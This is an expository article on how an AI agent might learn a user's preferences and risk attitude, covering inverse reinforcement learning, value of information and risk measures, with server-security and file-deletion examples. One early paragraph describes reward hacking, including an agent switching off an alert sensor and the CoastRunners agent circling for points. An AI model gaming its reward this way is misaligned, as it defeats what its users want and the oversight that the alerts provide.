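# Learning a user's risk preferences and ethical priorities to guide an AI agent, and valuing security information

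## Why an agent cannot read a user's priorities from ordinary behaviour

Preference learning is the study of how software can find out what a person wants and act on it. Usually, the software watches what the person does or collects their answers, estimates a numerical score for possible outcomes, and picks the actions that score well. This works tolerably for preferences that people act on every day, but much less well for priorities that surface only in an emergency, such as how much everyday convenience someone would give up to avoid an unlikely disaster, or which of two duties comes first when they cannot meet both.

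An agent that manages a small firm's server might receive an alert that someone may be copying the customer database. Most alerts of this kind are false alarms. The agent can cut the service, which stops all orders until a person has checked the machine, or leave it running. Even if the alert is equally likely to be real in both cases, a florist in the week before Mother's Day might well want the service left running, while a clinic with patient records would probably want it cut at once. The right choice depends on what the owner fears most, which nobody has told the agent.

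### The terms

In principle, the owner could write her priorities down as a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each step of an agent's behaviour. The agent then tries to make the total as large as possible. A reward function for chess is easy to write, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is harder to write one for a server, because most owners have never had to decide how many lost orders equal one leaked home address.

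So the agent has to work with a *reward model*, a learned estimate of the reward function the user would endorse. For example, a neural network could predict how the owner would rate each action the agent might take on the server. The reward model rates *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions, real or imagined, such as an alert, a shutdown, forty minutes without orders, and the discovery that the alarm was false. The agent also holds a *belief*, meaning its probabilities over what the user wants or over the state of the world. It might assign a 70% probability to the owner preferring a night without orders to the risk of a leak, and 3% to there being an intruder.

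*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores highly on the reward model but that the user would judge bad. If the reward model has learned only that the owner dislikes alerts, the agent can score well by switching off the sensor. Scoring rules that people write by hand have a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention an agent in the racing game CoastRunners that found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, so it never finished the course.

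*Safe exploration* is learning about an environment without entering states the user considers unacceptable. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of a robot that drives into a ditch and an agent that writes an embarrassing email to one's boss. It points out that in earlier methods for learning from human feedback, users gave feedback only on what the agent had done, so the robot had to drive into a ditch before a user could tell it that this was bad. On the server, the agent would have to wait for a leak to learn how much the owner minds one.

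### From choices to rewards

If the owner can't write the reward function, perhaps the agent can work it out by watching her. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning: ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to behaviour, and the inverse problem goes from behaviour back to a reward function. It needs some rule for how rewards produce choices, and the usual starting point is the logistic choice model. For two options A and B with total rewards R(A) and R(B),

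P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)) / σ))

The probability of choosing A rises with the difference in reward, and the noise parameter σ sets how steeply it rises. If A's reward is higher by 2, the person picks A about 88% of the time when σ = 1 and about 62% of the time when σ = 4. The probability of picking the better option approaches 100% as σ shrinks towards zero and 50% as σ grows.

The noise σ can be interpreted in different ways. In the economic tradition that Rawat and Rust survey, from McFadden's 1973 work on single choices to Rust's 1987 work on sequences of choices, people always choose the best option, but the observer cannot see all of their reasons. Machine-learning researchers more often treat the noise as error in the decision itself. The formula is the same either way, and it depends only on the ratio of the reward difference to σ. A reward difference of 2 with σ =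 1 therefore gives the same choice probabilities as a difference of 8 with σ = 4.

If an owner approves about half of the shutdowns the agent proposes, she may think the two options are evenly matched, or she may care a great deal but not have read the proposals. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by letting the noise vary with how much attention each comparison gets, and by adding a default tendency, such as a habit of clicking "approve". It proves that choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and default, however many choices there are. In one example, three items have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the majority chooses the item with the higher reward in every pairwise comparison. A standard logistic fit still ranks the second item above the first, because people attended much more closely to one pair than to the others.

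People can differ widely in how noisy their choices are. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars lay closer to a target angle. The steepness of the choice curve differed sixfold between participants. The task has a correct answer, so it isn't direct evidence about values, but it suggests that a single noise figure is unlikely to fit every user. Response times recovered some of the missing information, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was widest.

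Inference from behaviour can still be useful. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16–24%. But travellers make those trade-offs on every trip, while the owner of a small firm may weigh a leak against an outage only once, which would give an agent little behaviour to learn from.

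### Two value systems that agree on every ordinary day

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with the trolley problem. A train is heading towards some people, and the conductor can divert it onto another track, where it may hit others. A consequentialist, who judges by outcomes, wants the fewest people hurt. A deontologist, who puts duties and prohibitions first, will not divert the train into anyone. Both would act the same way if one track were empty, or if staying on course would hit fewer people than diverting. If nearly every recorded situation were of these kinds, the conductor's behaviour would reveal little about which view they held.

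The consequentialist and deontologist reward functions disagree only when both tracks have people on them and the current track has more. Both favour diverting if the other track is empty and staying if the current track is empty. Both also favour staying if the current track has fewer people, the consequentialist one because staying hurts fewer and the deontologist one because diverting would mean steering into people.

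Observing more choices in the common states cannot help the agent tell the two reward functions apart. Suppose it starts with even odds between them. Each observed choice multiplies the odds by the probability of that choice under one function divided by its probability under the other. In the common states both functions assign the same rewards, so the logistic formula gives the same probability for both and the multiplier is 1. The odds are therefore still even after a million observations. In the rare state, if one function rates an option 2 higher than the alternative, the other rates it 2 lower, and σ = 1, a single choice changes the odds by a factor of about 7.

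(Strictly, the two functions have to assign the same numbers in the common states. If they agreed only on which option is better, the frequency of slips would in principle tell them apart, though an agent would then need to know σ.)

A server owner who dreads a leak and one who dreads an outage both want backups, updates installed at a quiet hour, and a site that loads quickly, so years of logs fit either of them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent (2026)* makes the point more generally: even for a person who follows a version of the logistic rule, the guarantees on how close an estimated reward function comes to the true one depend on how often the person visited each state. The owner has almost never visited the states that matter most here. Waiting for more visits would be a form of unsafe exploration, which is why Reddy and colleagues' algorithm, ReQueST, generates hypothetical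 examples of such states and asks the user about them.

A further ambiguity remains even after the agent has watched someone in every state. We can give each state an arbitrary number and change any reward function so that entering a state adds its number (suitably discounted) and leaving it subtracts the number. These changes cancel along the trajectory, so the best behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II (2026)* states the theorem that expert behaviour alone identifies the reward function only up to adjustments of this kind. Rawat and Rust explain that this does harm if the environment starts to respond differently to actions, because the changes no longer cancel and reward functions that used to fit equally well lead to different behaviour. An agent that can shut a server down within a second of an alert faces a different environment from an owner who sees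 the alert when she reads her email at breakfast.

### Goals and mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent knows the rule linking rewards to choices. Suppose it doesn't, and the owner has put off a security update for eight months. She may think a break-in would be no great loss, or she may lie awake worrying about one and procrastinate anyway. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but they call for opposite responses to the alert.

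Armstrong and Mindermann presented a proof at the NeurIPS conference in 2018 that an agent cannot infer a person's reward function from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and lapses. The agent sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and simply outputs the behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already covers an agent that knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

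Their poker example is more concrete. Alice holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. In this hand, the reward function for the second motive is the exact negative of the reward function for the first, and the call is consistent with both.

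Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and they argue that this measure favours the wrong pairs. A program that says a person wants exactly whatever she does, and pursues it perfectly, is hardly longer than one that describes only her behaviour. A sensible account must also include many details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is qualitative, and they label it a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one. Another of their results, which does not need the conjecture, is that reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner leaves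 the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. An agent therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether a person is pursuing a goal competently or pursuing the opposite goal with perfect incompetence.

The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where two theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable for prediction. An agent acting for someone must still choose which of the two reward functions to follow.

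People do infer each other's aims, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions*. Any method that avoids the theorem's result relies on at least one.

The logistic model is itself such an assumption, namely that people choose better options more often and that their errors are noise. It fails for the procrastinating owner, who makes the same error every week. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier theory to note that the noisy-rationality model leads to the right policy only when the real person takes the best action more often than any other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate,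 2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, so the important question is how much error the inference can tolerate. Findings on this tolerance are mixed. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which better behaviour models gave smaller errors in the inferred reward, while Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that in some continuous settings a tiny error in the behaviour model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

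An agent can also assume the reward of one action in every state. If it knows how the environment works and how the person discounts the future, the logistic model then lets it recover the other rewards. Rawat and Rust call the assumed reward "far from innocuous", because a wrong value still fits the observed behaviour perfectly and causes errors only in predictions about new conditions. Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a system on behaviour from tasks where the goal is already known, so that it learns how people's actions, including clumsy ones, relate to their aims. This method requires the same kind of behaviour in training and in use, and records of small-firm owners' behaviour during real break-ins, with their true priorities attached, would be hard to obtain.

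Asking users about their priorities also rests on a normative assumption, that what people say about an imagined case reflects what they would endorse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change people's assessments of their own values. Still, an agent can ask about the rare situations where value systems disagree, and ordinary behaviour almost never includes them.

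The alert raises the probability of an intrusion, but whether that should change what the agent does depends on how bad the owner thinks a leak is compared with a night without orders. The agent needs at least a belief about this preference to calculate what the alert is worth. It also needs one to decide what, if anything, to ask the owner, because a question can be worth waking her for only if her answer could change whether the agent cuts the service or keeps it running.

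## How to value an answer or a signal before it arrives

An agent can calculate the value of an answer before receiving it. For each possible answer, it finds the action it would choose and how well it expects that action to turn out. It averages these expected results, weighting each by the probability of that answer, then subtracts the expected result of the best action it could choose without the answer. The difference is the *value of information*.

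In symbols, let θ be whatever the agent is unsure about, b(θ) its current belief, and U(a, θ) the worth of action a to the user when θ is the truth. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(a, θ)

Suppose a question q has possible answers y, and b_y is the belief the agent would hold after hearing y. Then

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The unknown θ can concern the user or the world, and the "answer" can be a person's reply, an alert or a line in a log.

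Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) developed this calculation in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* for choices such as whether to accept a batch of purchased parts that may contain defects. They distinguish perfect information, which reveals θ exactly, from sample information, which only shifts the probabilities. They define the net gain as the value of the information minus the cost of getting it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to decide when a language model should question its user, and credits the 1961 book and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

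This subtraction requires measuring the trouble of asking and the consequences of acting on the same scale. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that the scale need not be money, and suggest the number of patients cured or hours of research instead. The server owner's scale would have to measure both a broken night's sleep and a leaked database.

### A question about old files

Suppose an agent is clearing a full disk and finds a folder of old files. Deleting them gains 10 if the user does not need them and loses 100 if she does. Keeping them gains 0. If p is the probability that she needs them, deletion has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. This is positive when p is below 1/11, about 9%, so if the agent cannot ask her, it deletes the files below that threshold and keeps them above it.

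Now suppose the agent can ask and the user's answer is always right. It will delete the files only when she doesn't need them, which gives an expected value of 10(1 − p). Subtracting the value of acting now gives the value of the answer:

- 100p when p is at most 1/11. The agent was going to delete the files, and the answer saves it from a loss of 100 with probability p.
- 10(1 − p) when p is above 1/11. The agent was going to keep the files, and the answer lets it collect 10 with probability 1 − p.

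The value peaks at about 9.1, when p = 1/11 and the agent has no preference between deleting and keeping.

Raiffa and Schlaifer reach the same figure using *opportunity loss*, which is how much worse the chosen action is than the best action given the truth. At p = 5%, the agent would delete the files. This is the right choice 95% of the time, but 5% of the time it leaves the user 100 worse off than keeping them would have, so the expected opportunity loss is 5. A perfect answer removes this loss, so it is worth 5. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that people often find opportunity losses easier to judge than total values, because anything common to both actions cancels out. A shopkeeper may not know what share of the office costs belongs to one order, but she can probably say how much profit she loses by stocking too little.

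Other evidence about whether the user needs the files in the folder, such as access logs or a colleague's answer, can't be worth more than a perfect answer. The agent therefore shouldn't spend more than 9.1 on getting it.

Real answers are less reliable. Suppose the user's memory is right nine times in ten, whether or not she needs the files. At p = 1/11, the answer "I need them" raises the probability to 47% and the agent keeps them, while "I don't" lowers it to about 1% and the agent deletes them. The question is worth 7.3, down from 9.1. At p = 1/2, it is worth nothing, because even after "I don't" there is a 10% chance that she needs the files, which is still above 1/11. The agent therefore keeps them whatever she says. At this p, asking her would be useful only if her memory were right more than 10 times in 11.

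All these figures depend on the user's priorities as well as on p. If p is 5%, a perfect answer is worth 0.5 if she values the files at 10 instead of 100, and 9.5 if she values them at 1,000.

The agent's starting belief matters just as much. Raiffa and Schlaifer observe that people who start with quite different beliefs will often choose the same action after seeing a large sample, but that the decision whether to collect any evidence at all generally depends critically on the starting belief. In the file example, a perfect answer is worth 1 at p = 1% and 9 at p = 9%.

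### Why the most uncertain question may not be the best one

A simpler rule is to ask about whatever the agent is most unsure of. *Information gain* is the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer, usually measured in bits. If the agent thinks the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes with probability p, its uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 0 when the agent is sure and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 1/2. A perfect answer removes all of this uncertainty.

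| Probability that the user needs the files | Best action now | Value of a perfect answer | Value of an answer that is right 90% of the time | Bits gained from a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | delete | 1.0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5% | delete | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.29 |
| 9.1% (1/11) | either | 9.1 | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| 30% | keep | 7.0 | 3.3 | 0.88 |
| 50% | keep | 5.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | keep | 1.0 | 0 | 0.47 |

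A perfect answer is worth 5 at both p = 5% and p = 50%, although it removes more than three times as much uncertainty at p = 50%. The less reliable answer provides more information at p = 50% than at p = 1/11 (0.53 bits versus 0.19), but it is worth nothing at p = 50% and 7.3 at p = 1/11.

Information gain also doesn't depend on the stakes. If every gain and loss in the example were a thousand times larger, the value of information would be too, but the number of bits would stay the same. Dong and colleagues make this objection to methods that ask a question whenever a model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Information gain can still be a sensible measure when an agent is learning about a user to make later decisions that it cannot yet list, because calculating the value of information requires a list of actions to compare.

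### When free information helps

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers expected utility for a decision-maker who maximises it. Skyrms adds in *The Value of Knowledge* that waiting for the information is strictly better if it has any chance of changing the decision.

The file example at p = 5% shows how the proof works. Deleting contributes 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from the case where the user doesn't need the files, and 0.05 × (−100) = −5 from the case where she does. Keeping contributes 0 in both. An agent that acts now has to choose one action for both cases, so it gets the larger of 4.5 and 0. An agent that waits can choose separately in each case, and gets 9.5 from the first and 0 from the second. In general, if g(a, y) is the probability of answer y times the expected worth of action a given that answer, then

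Σ_y max_a g(a, y) ≥ max_a Σ_y g(a, y)

The left side is the value of choosing after the answer, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left can't be smaller, because an agent that has heard the answer can still do what it would have done without it.

The theorem is older than Good's proof. Skyrms notes that L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954, and that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched another in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Ramsey's sketch, later printed as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), uses a diagram that also explains the zeros in the table. The diagram plots the value of the best action now against p. For the files, the line falls from 10 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1/11, and is flat from there on. An answer moves the agent to one of two points on this line. The value of the answer is the height, measured at the starting p, of a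 straight line between those points above the original line. Because the original line bends upwards, this height is never negative. At p = 1/2, an answer that is right 90% of the time moves p to 10% or 90%. Both points are on the flat part, so the answer's value is zero.

Skyrms explains that the proof assumes getting the information uses no resources and doesn't change the facts or the available actions. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. An agent could make a similar mistake if it waited so long for a reply about the files that the disk filled up and the server stopped.

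The decision-maker must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to implant a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The prisoner would do better not to look at the result. Skyrms also describes a proof by Paul Graves that covers cases where experience makes something more or less probable without making it certain, as long as the person regards the coming change in belief as legitimate learning. This means that if they suppose their probability for a claim will end up at 30%, their current probability for it, given that supposition, must also be 30%.

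The proof also assumes Savage's version of decision theory, in which the probabilities of the possible states do not depend on the action. The theorem fails under evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it indicates about the world. Skyrms's example is a variant of Newcomb's problem, with a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. A fairly accurate predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. He would refuse a free look inside first, because he knows that he would then take both boxes whatever he saw, and this would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false"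 and examines its presuppositions. The theorem can also fail for people whose attitude to risk leads them to weight the worst outcomes by more than their probability.

The most practical limitation for an agent that questions users is probably that the theorem uses the decision-maker's own probabilities. Suppose the agent is at p = 1/2 and believes the user's answers are right 99% of the time, but they are right only 80% of the time. The question is free and, by the agent's own calculation, well worth asking. The agent will then delete the files whenever she says she doesn't need them, for an average loss of 6. Without asking, it would have kept them and lost nothing.

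### More than one question

With two actions and one question, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. But Raiffa and Schlaifer write that in most practical applications numerical analysis would be "extremely difficult if not impossible", because there are too many possible states of the world and experimental results to go through. Much of their book is about families of probability distributions for which a formula can replace this enumeration.

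Allowing several questions makes the calculation even harder, because the value of asking one now depends on what the agent might ask next. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton explain in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that an exact calculation has to consider every possible sequence of observations. With ten yes-or-no questions, each either unasked, answered yes or answered no, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states of knowledge to plan for. With twenty questions, there are about 3.5 billion.

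According to Heckerman and colleagues, practitioners have therefore relied on a *myopic* approximation, valuing each question as if it were the last before the agent acts. Dong and colleagues also look one question ahead.

This shortcut can fail when answers are useful only in combination. Suppose the files are safe to delete only if their project has closed and a backup exists, and that these conditions are independent, each with probability 1/2. The payoffs are as before. The files are safe with probability 1/4, so the agent keeps them. If it asks only about the project and learns that it has closed, the probability rises to 1/2. Deleting would still lose 45 on average, so the agent still keeps the files and the question is worth nothing. The same is true if it asks only about the backup. If it asks both questions, it has a 1/4 chance of learning that the files are safe and gaining 10 by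 deleting them, so the two answers together are worth 2.5.

Suppose each question reduces the payoff by 1. An agent that looks only one question ahead values each question at −1, so it asks neither and keeps the files forever. A better plan is to ask about the project first, then ask about the backup only if the project has closed. Asking under this plan reduces the payoff by 1.5 on average, for a net gain of 1. The myopic agent would ask about the backup if it knew the project had closed, because that question would then be worth 5 on its own, but it never finds out because it doesn't ask about the project.

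By the agent's own probabilities, the myopic rule may lead it to stop asking too soon, but will not lead it to ask when it should have acted at once. If the value of a single question outweighs the burden of asking it, then asking it and acting on the answer is already better than acting now, and the option of asking more questions can only add to that advantage. The agent may still ask the wrong question first.

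Adding up the separate values of several questions doesn't solve the problem, because answers can also duplicate each other. If the user and her colleague both know for certain whether she needs the files, at p = 1/11 each answer is worth 9.1 alone, and the two together are still worth 9.1. The agent could instead value every pair of questions as a unit, which would account for the case of the project and the backup. Ten questions make a manageable 45 pairs, but 1,023 combinations of all sizes, before considering the order in which to ask.

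## Inferring how a user weighs risk

In the file example, at a 5% chance that the user needs the files, deleting them is worth 4.5 on average and keeping them is worth 0, so the agent, which compares only averages, deletes them. A user could agree with these figures and still want the files kept, because she would rather give up a gain of 10 than run a 5% risk of losing 100. Her *risk attitude* is how she ranks options with the same average outcome but a different spread. A risk-averse person prefers the smaller spread, a risk-seeking person prefers the larger one, and a risk-neutral person has no preference.

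*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two bets on a coin flip. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an average outcome of 4.5, so an agent that looks only at averages would treat them as equally good, though almost nobody else would.

### Three explanations for one payment

Suppose a user will pay up to $60 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $5,000. Her average loss without insurance is $50, so she is willing to pay $10 more than that. She may believe the chance of a loss is 1.2%, which would make her average loss $60. She may accept the 1% but expect the loss to hurt as much as losing $6,000, perhaps because the laptop she is insuring has her photographs on it. Or she may accept both numbers and simply dislike the gamble.

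An agent that buys her insurance should act differently depending on which explanation is right. If she has the probability wrong, she would probably want the agent to use the right one and pay no more than $50. If she is worried about the photographs, the agent should pay the $60 or, better, back them up. If she is risk averse, people disagree about whether the agent should be as cautious as she is.

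The agent can separate these explanations by asking further questions. Stating the probability rules out the first, if she believes the figure, and asking about a loss of money alone rules out the second. To learn what kind of risk aversion remains, the agent needs a formal account of risk aversion.

### Formal accounts of risk attitude

One account averages *utility*, the subjective worth of an outcome, instead of money. If each extra dollar adds less utility as a person gets richer, losing $5,000 lowers her utility more than a hundred times as much as losing $50. A person whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth, and who has about $15,800, would pay up to $60 for the insurance.

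*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost over some worst fraction of cases. Someone who considers only the worst 5% would pay up to $1,000 for the insurance, because the 1% of cases with a $5,000 loss make up a fifth of that 5%. A limit of $60 implies much milder risk aversion, equivalent to averaging over the worst 83% of cases.

*Risk-weighted expected utility*, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With outcomes x₁ to xₙ ordered from worst to best,

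REU = u(x₁) + Σ_{i≥2} r(P(xᵢ or better)) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

If r leaves probabilities unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. If r squares them, improvements count for less and the person is risk averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100. Its average is 50, but its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so a person who squares probabilities turns it down.

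Risk weighting can explain choices that a curved utility function cannot. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies the opposite. If someone values $5 million twice as much as $1 million, and the risk-weighting function r squares probabilities, the certain $1 million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.990. The 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.020 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.012, so risk weighting reproduces both preferences.

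Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published *prospect theory* in 1979 to describe how people choose, rather than how they should. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain but take it when they stand to lose. They also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) describes training agents on a later version of the theory and gives w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^η) as one possible weighting function. With η = 0.7, it turns 1% into 5.4% and 90% into 81%. When a loss is unlikely, overweighting its probability encourages people to insure, but their tendency to take risks with losses discourages it, so the theory's prediction depends on which effect is stronger.

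The wording of a question can change the reference point. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment about an epidemic expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described as lives saved, 72% of people chose to save 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. A server owner might likewise give different answers to questions about "orders saved" and "orders lost".

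All these accounts can fit the $60 payment. The table shows what each one, once fitted to that payment, predicts the user would pay at higher probabilities that she knows and accepts.

| Explanation fitted to the $60 payment | To avoid a 50% chance of losing $5,000 | To avoid a 90% chance of losing $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| She thought the 1% risk was 1.2% | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| The loss feels like $6,000 | $3,000 | $5,400 |
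| Logarithmic utility, wealth of $15,800 | $2,740 | $4,580 |
| CVaR over the worst 83% of cases | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Prospect-theory weighting alone, η = 0.97 | $2,480 | $4,470 |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p^1.2 | $2,830 | $4,690 |

The second and fourth rows match at 50% and differ by $400 at 90%. Changing the stakes also helps distinguish risk preferences. To avoid a 1% chance of losing $50, the person with logarithmic utility would pay the average loss of 50 cents, while the risk-weighted person would still pay 20% more.

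### What an average of rewards leaves out

Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent to maximise its average total reward. Suppose an agent can accept a certain loss of 10 or take a 1% chance of losing 900. It takes the gamble because the average loss is 9, which is less than 10. But in the worst 5% of cases, the gamble loses 180 on average, so a user who cares about those cases would strongly prefer the certain loss of 10.

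(The figure of 180 requires some care with the definition. Ramasubramanian and colleagues give two formulas for CVaR. One averages all costs at or above a cut-off, and the other finds the smallest value of s + E[max(Y − s, 0)] / (1 − α), where Y is the cost and α is 0.95 for the worst 5%. They agree when costs vary continuously. Here the cut-off is 0, so the first formula averages over every case and gives 9, while the second gives 180.)

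Increasing the penalty for the rare loss fixes only this one choice. The user in the example would accept a sure cost of up to 180 to avoid the gamble. To reproduce that choice, the reward function has to count the loss of 900 as 18,000. If the chance of the loss later rises to 50%, the agent will accept a sure cost of up to 9,000 to avoid losing 900.

An agent's caution also depends on whether it applies the user's risk attitude to each decision or to the total. If the agent faces the same gamble 100 times, independently, the worst 5% of totals average about 3,100, or 31 per gamble. Adding up 100 separate CVaR values of 180 gives 18,000, so an agent that applied CVaR to each gamble would be far more cautious than one that applied it to the total. Ramasubramanian and colleagues' agents add up the prospect-theory values of individual steps, which makes learning easier but assumes that the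 user thinks about risk one step at a time.

Learning the reward from human feedback doesn't avoid the difficulty. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, observe that most methods for learning from preferences maximise the mean reward. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used simple grid worlds to test whether a well-known agent of this kind, introduced by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, would adopt the user's risk attitude. Their one-page abstract reports shortcomings but no scores, so it doesn't show how far the agent's behaviour was from what users wanted. They attribute the shortcomings to the learning algorithm, which doesn't account for risk, and to the preference data, which may contain no information about risk because of how the questions are put.

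The example illustrates the second reason. Suppose the user compares recordings of completed runs with costs of 0, 10 and 900. She prefers 0 to 10 and 10 to 900 whatever her risk attitude. None of the recordings shows a 1% chance, so she never has to choose between the gamble and the sure cost. More comparisons of this kind would improve the estimate of how bad each outcome is but still leave her risk attitude unknown.

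### Inferring risk attitude from behaviour

In 2017 Majumdar and co-authors introduced *risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's risk attitude and, if necessary, her reward function from her choices. According to *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), they assumed that the person follows a *coherent* risk measure. Such a measure rises by 10 if every loss rises by 10, doubles if every loss doubles, never falls when every outcome gets worse, and never gives two combined risks a higher value than the sum of their separate values. CVaR meets these conditions, but Ramasubramanian and colleagues note that prospect theory does not. A method restricted to coherent measures would therefore misdescribe people who overweight small probabilities as prospect theory predicts.

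A person's behaviour in a single environment is usually consistent with several risk attitudes. According to *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, later researchers proposed designing new environments in which further demonstrations would narrow the possibilities. This can be hard when the stakes are real. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which recovered risk preferences in a grid world and a model of ride-sharing passengers, notes that an informative situation may be so risky that the person refuses to take part. For example, a server owner is unlikely to accept a real 1% chance of a leak to help her agent learn.

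### Asking instead of watching

In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) ask the user to choose between two risky options at a time, infer from her choices how she weighs risk, and train an agent to weigh it the same way.

A *distortion riskmetric* describes the user's risk attitude by ordering outcomes by cost and weighting each according to its place in the order. Equal weights give the mean. Putting all the weight evenly on the worst 5% gives CVaR, and putting it at a single point gives *value at risk*, such as the cost that 90% of cases do not exceed. Other distortion riskmetrics measure the gap between good and bad outcomes. Risk-weighted expected utility is also a distortion riskmetric if utility is linear in cost.

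The questions are choices between investment portfolios. In one example, the worst loss is 13 for portfolio A and 10 for portfolio B, but in 80% of cases the loss is at most 7 for A and 9 for B. A user who considers only the worst loss picks B, and one who goes by the 80% figure picks A.

The elicitation works as follows:

1. List the candidate riskmetrics (19 in the experiments) and give each the same probability.
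2. Take the two most probable candidates and ask the question that best separates them. This is the one with the highest product of two *regrets*, each being how much worse one candidate rates the option that the other would choose. If both would choose the same option, the product is zero. Occasionally (1% of the time in the experiments), pick two candidates at random instead.
3. Multiply each candidate's probability by 0.55 if it predicted the user's choice and by 0.45 if it didn't, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
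4. Repeat until the result settles or the questions run out, and keep the most probable candidate.

Each answer therefore changes the odds between two disagreeing candidates by a factor of only 1.22. Starting from even odds, a candidate reaches 95% probability once about 15 more answers have favoured it than the other. If the candidates disagree on every question, this takes about 18 questions for a user whose answers match her true preference 90% of the time, and about 74 for one whose answers match it 60% of the time. The small factor limits the effect of mistaken answers, but the estimate loses some information because a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

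In simulations with questions built from 100 stocks, the probability of the true risk metric approached 1 both for users who chose carefully and for users who picked their preferred option only 60% of the time. The less consistent users needed around 100 questions. Choosing questions adaptively was faster than choosing pairs of candidates at random.

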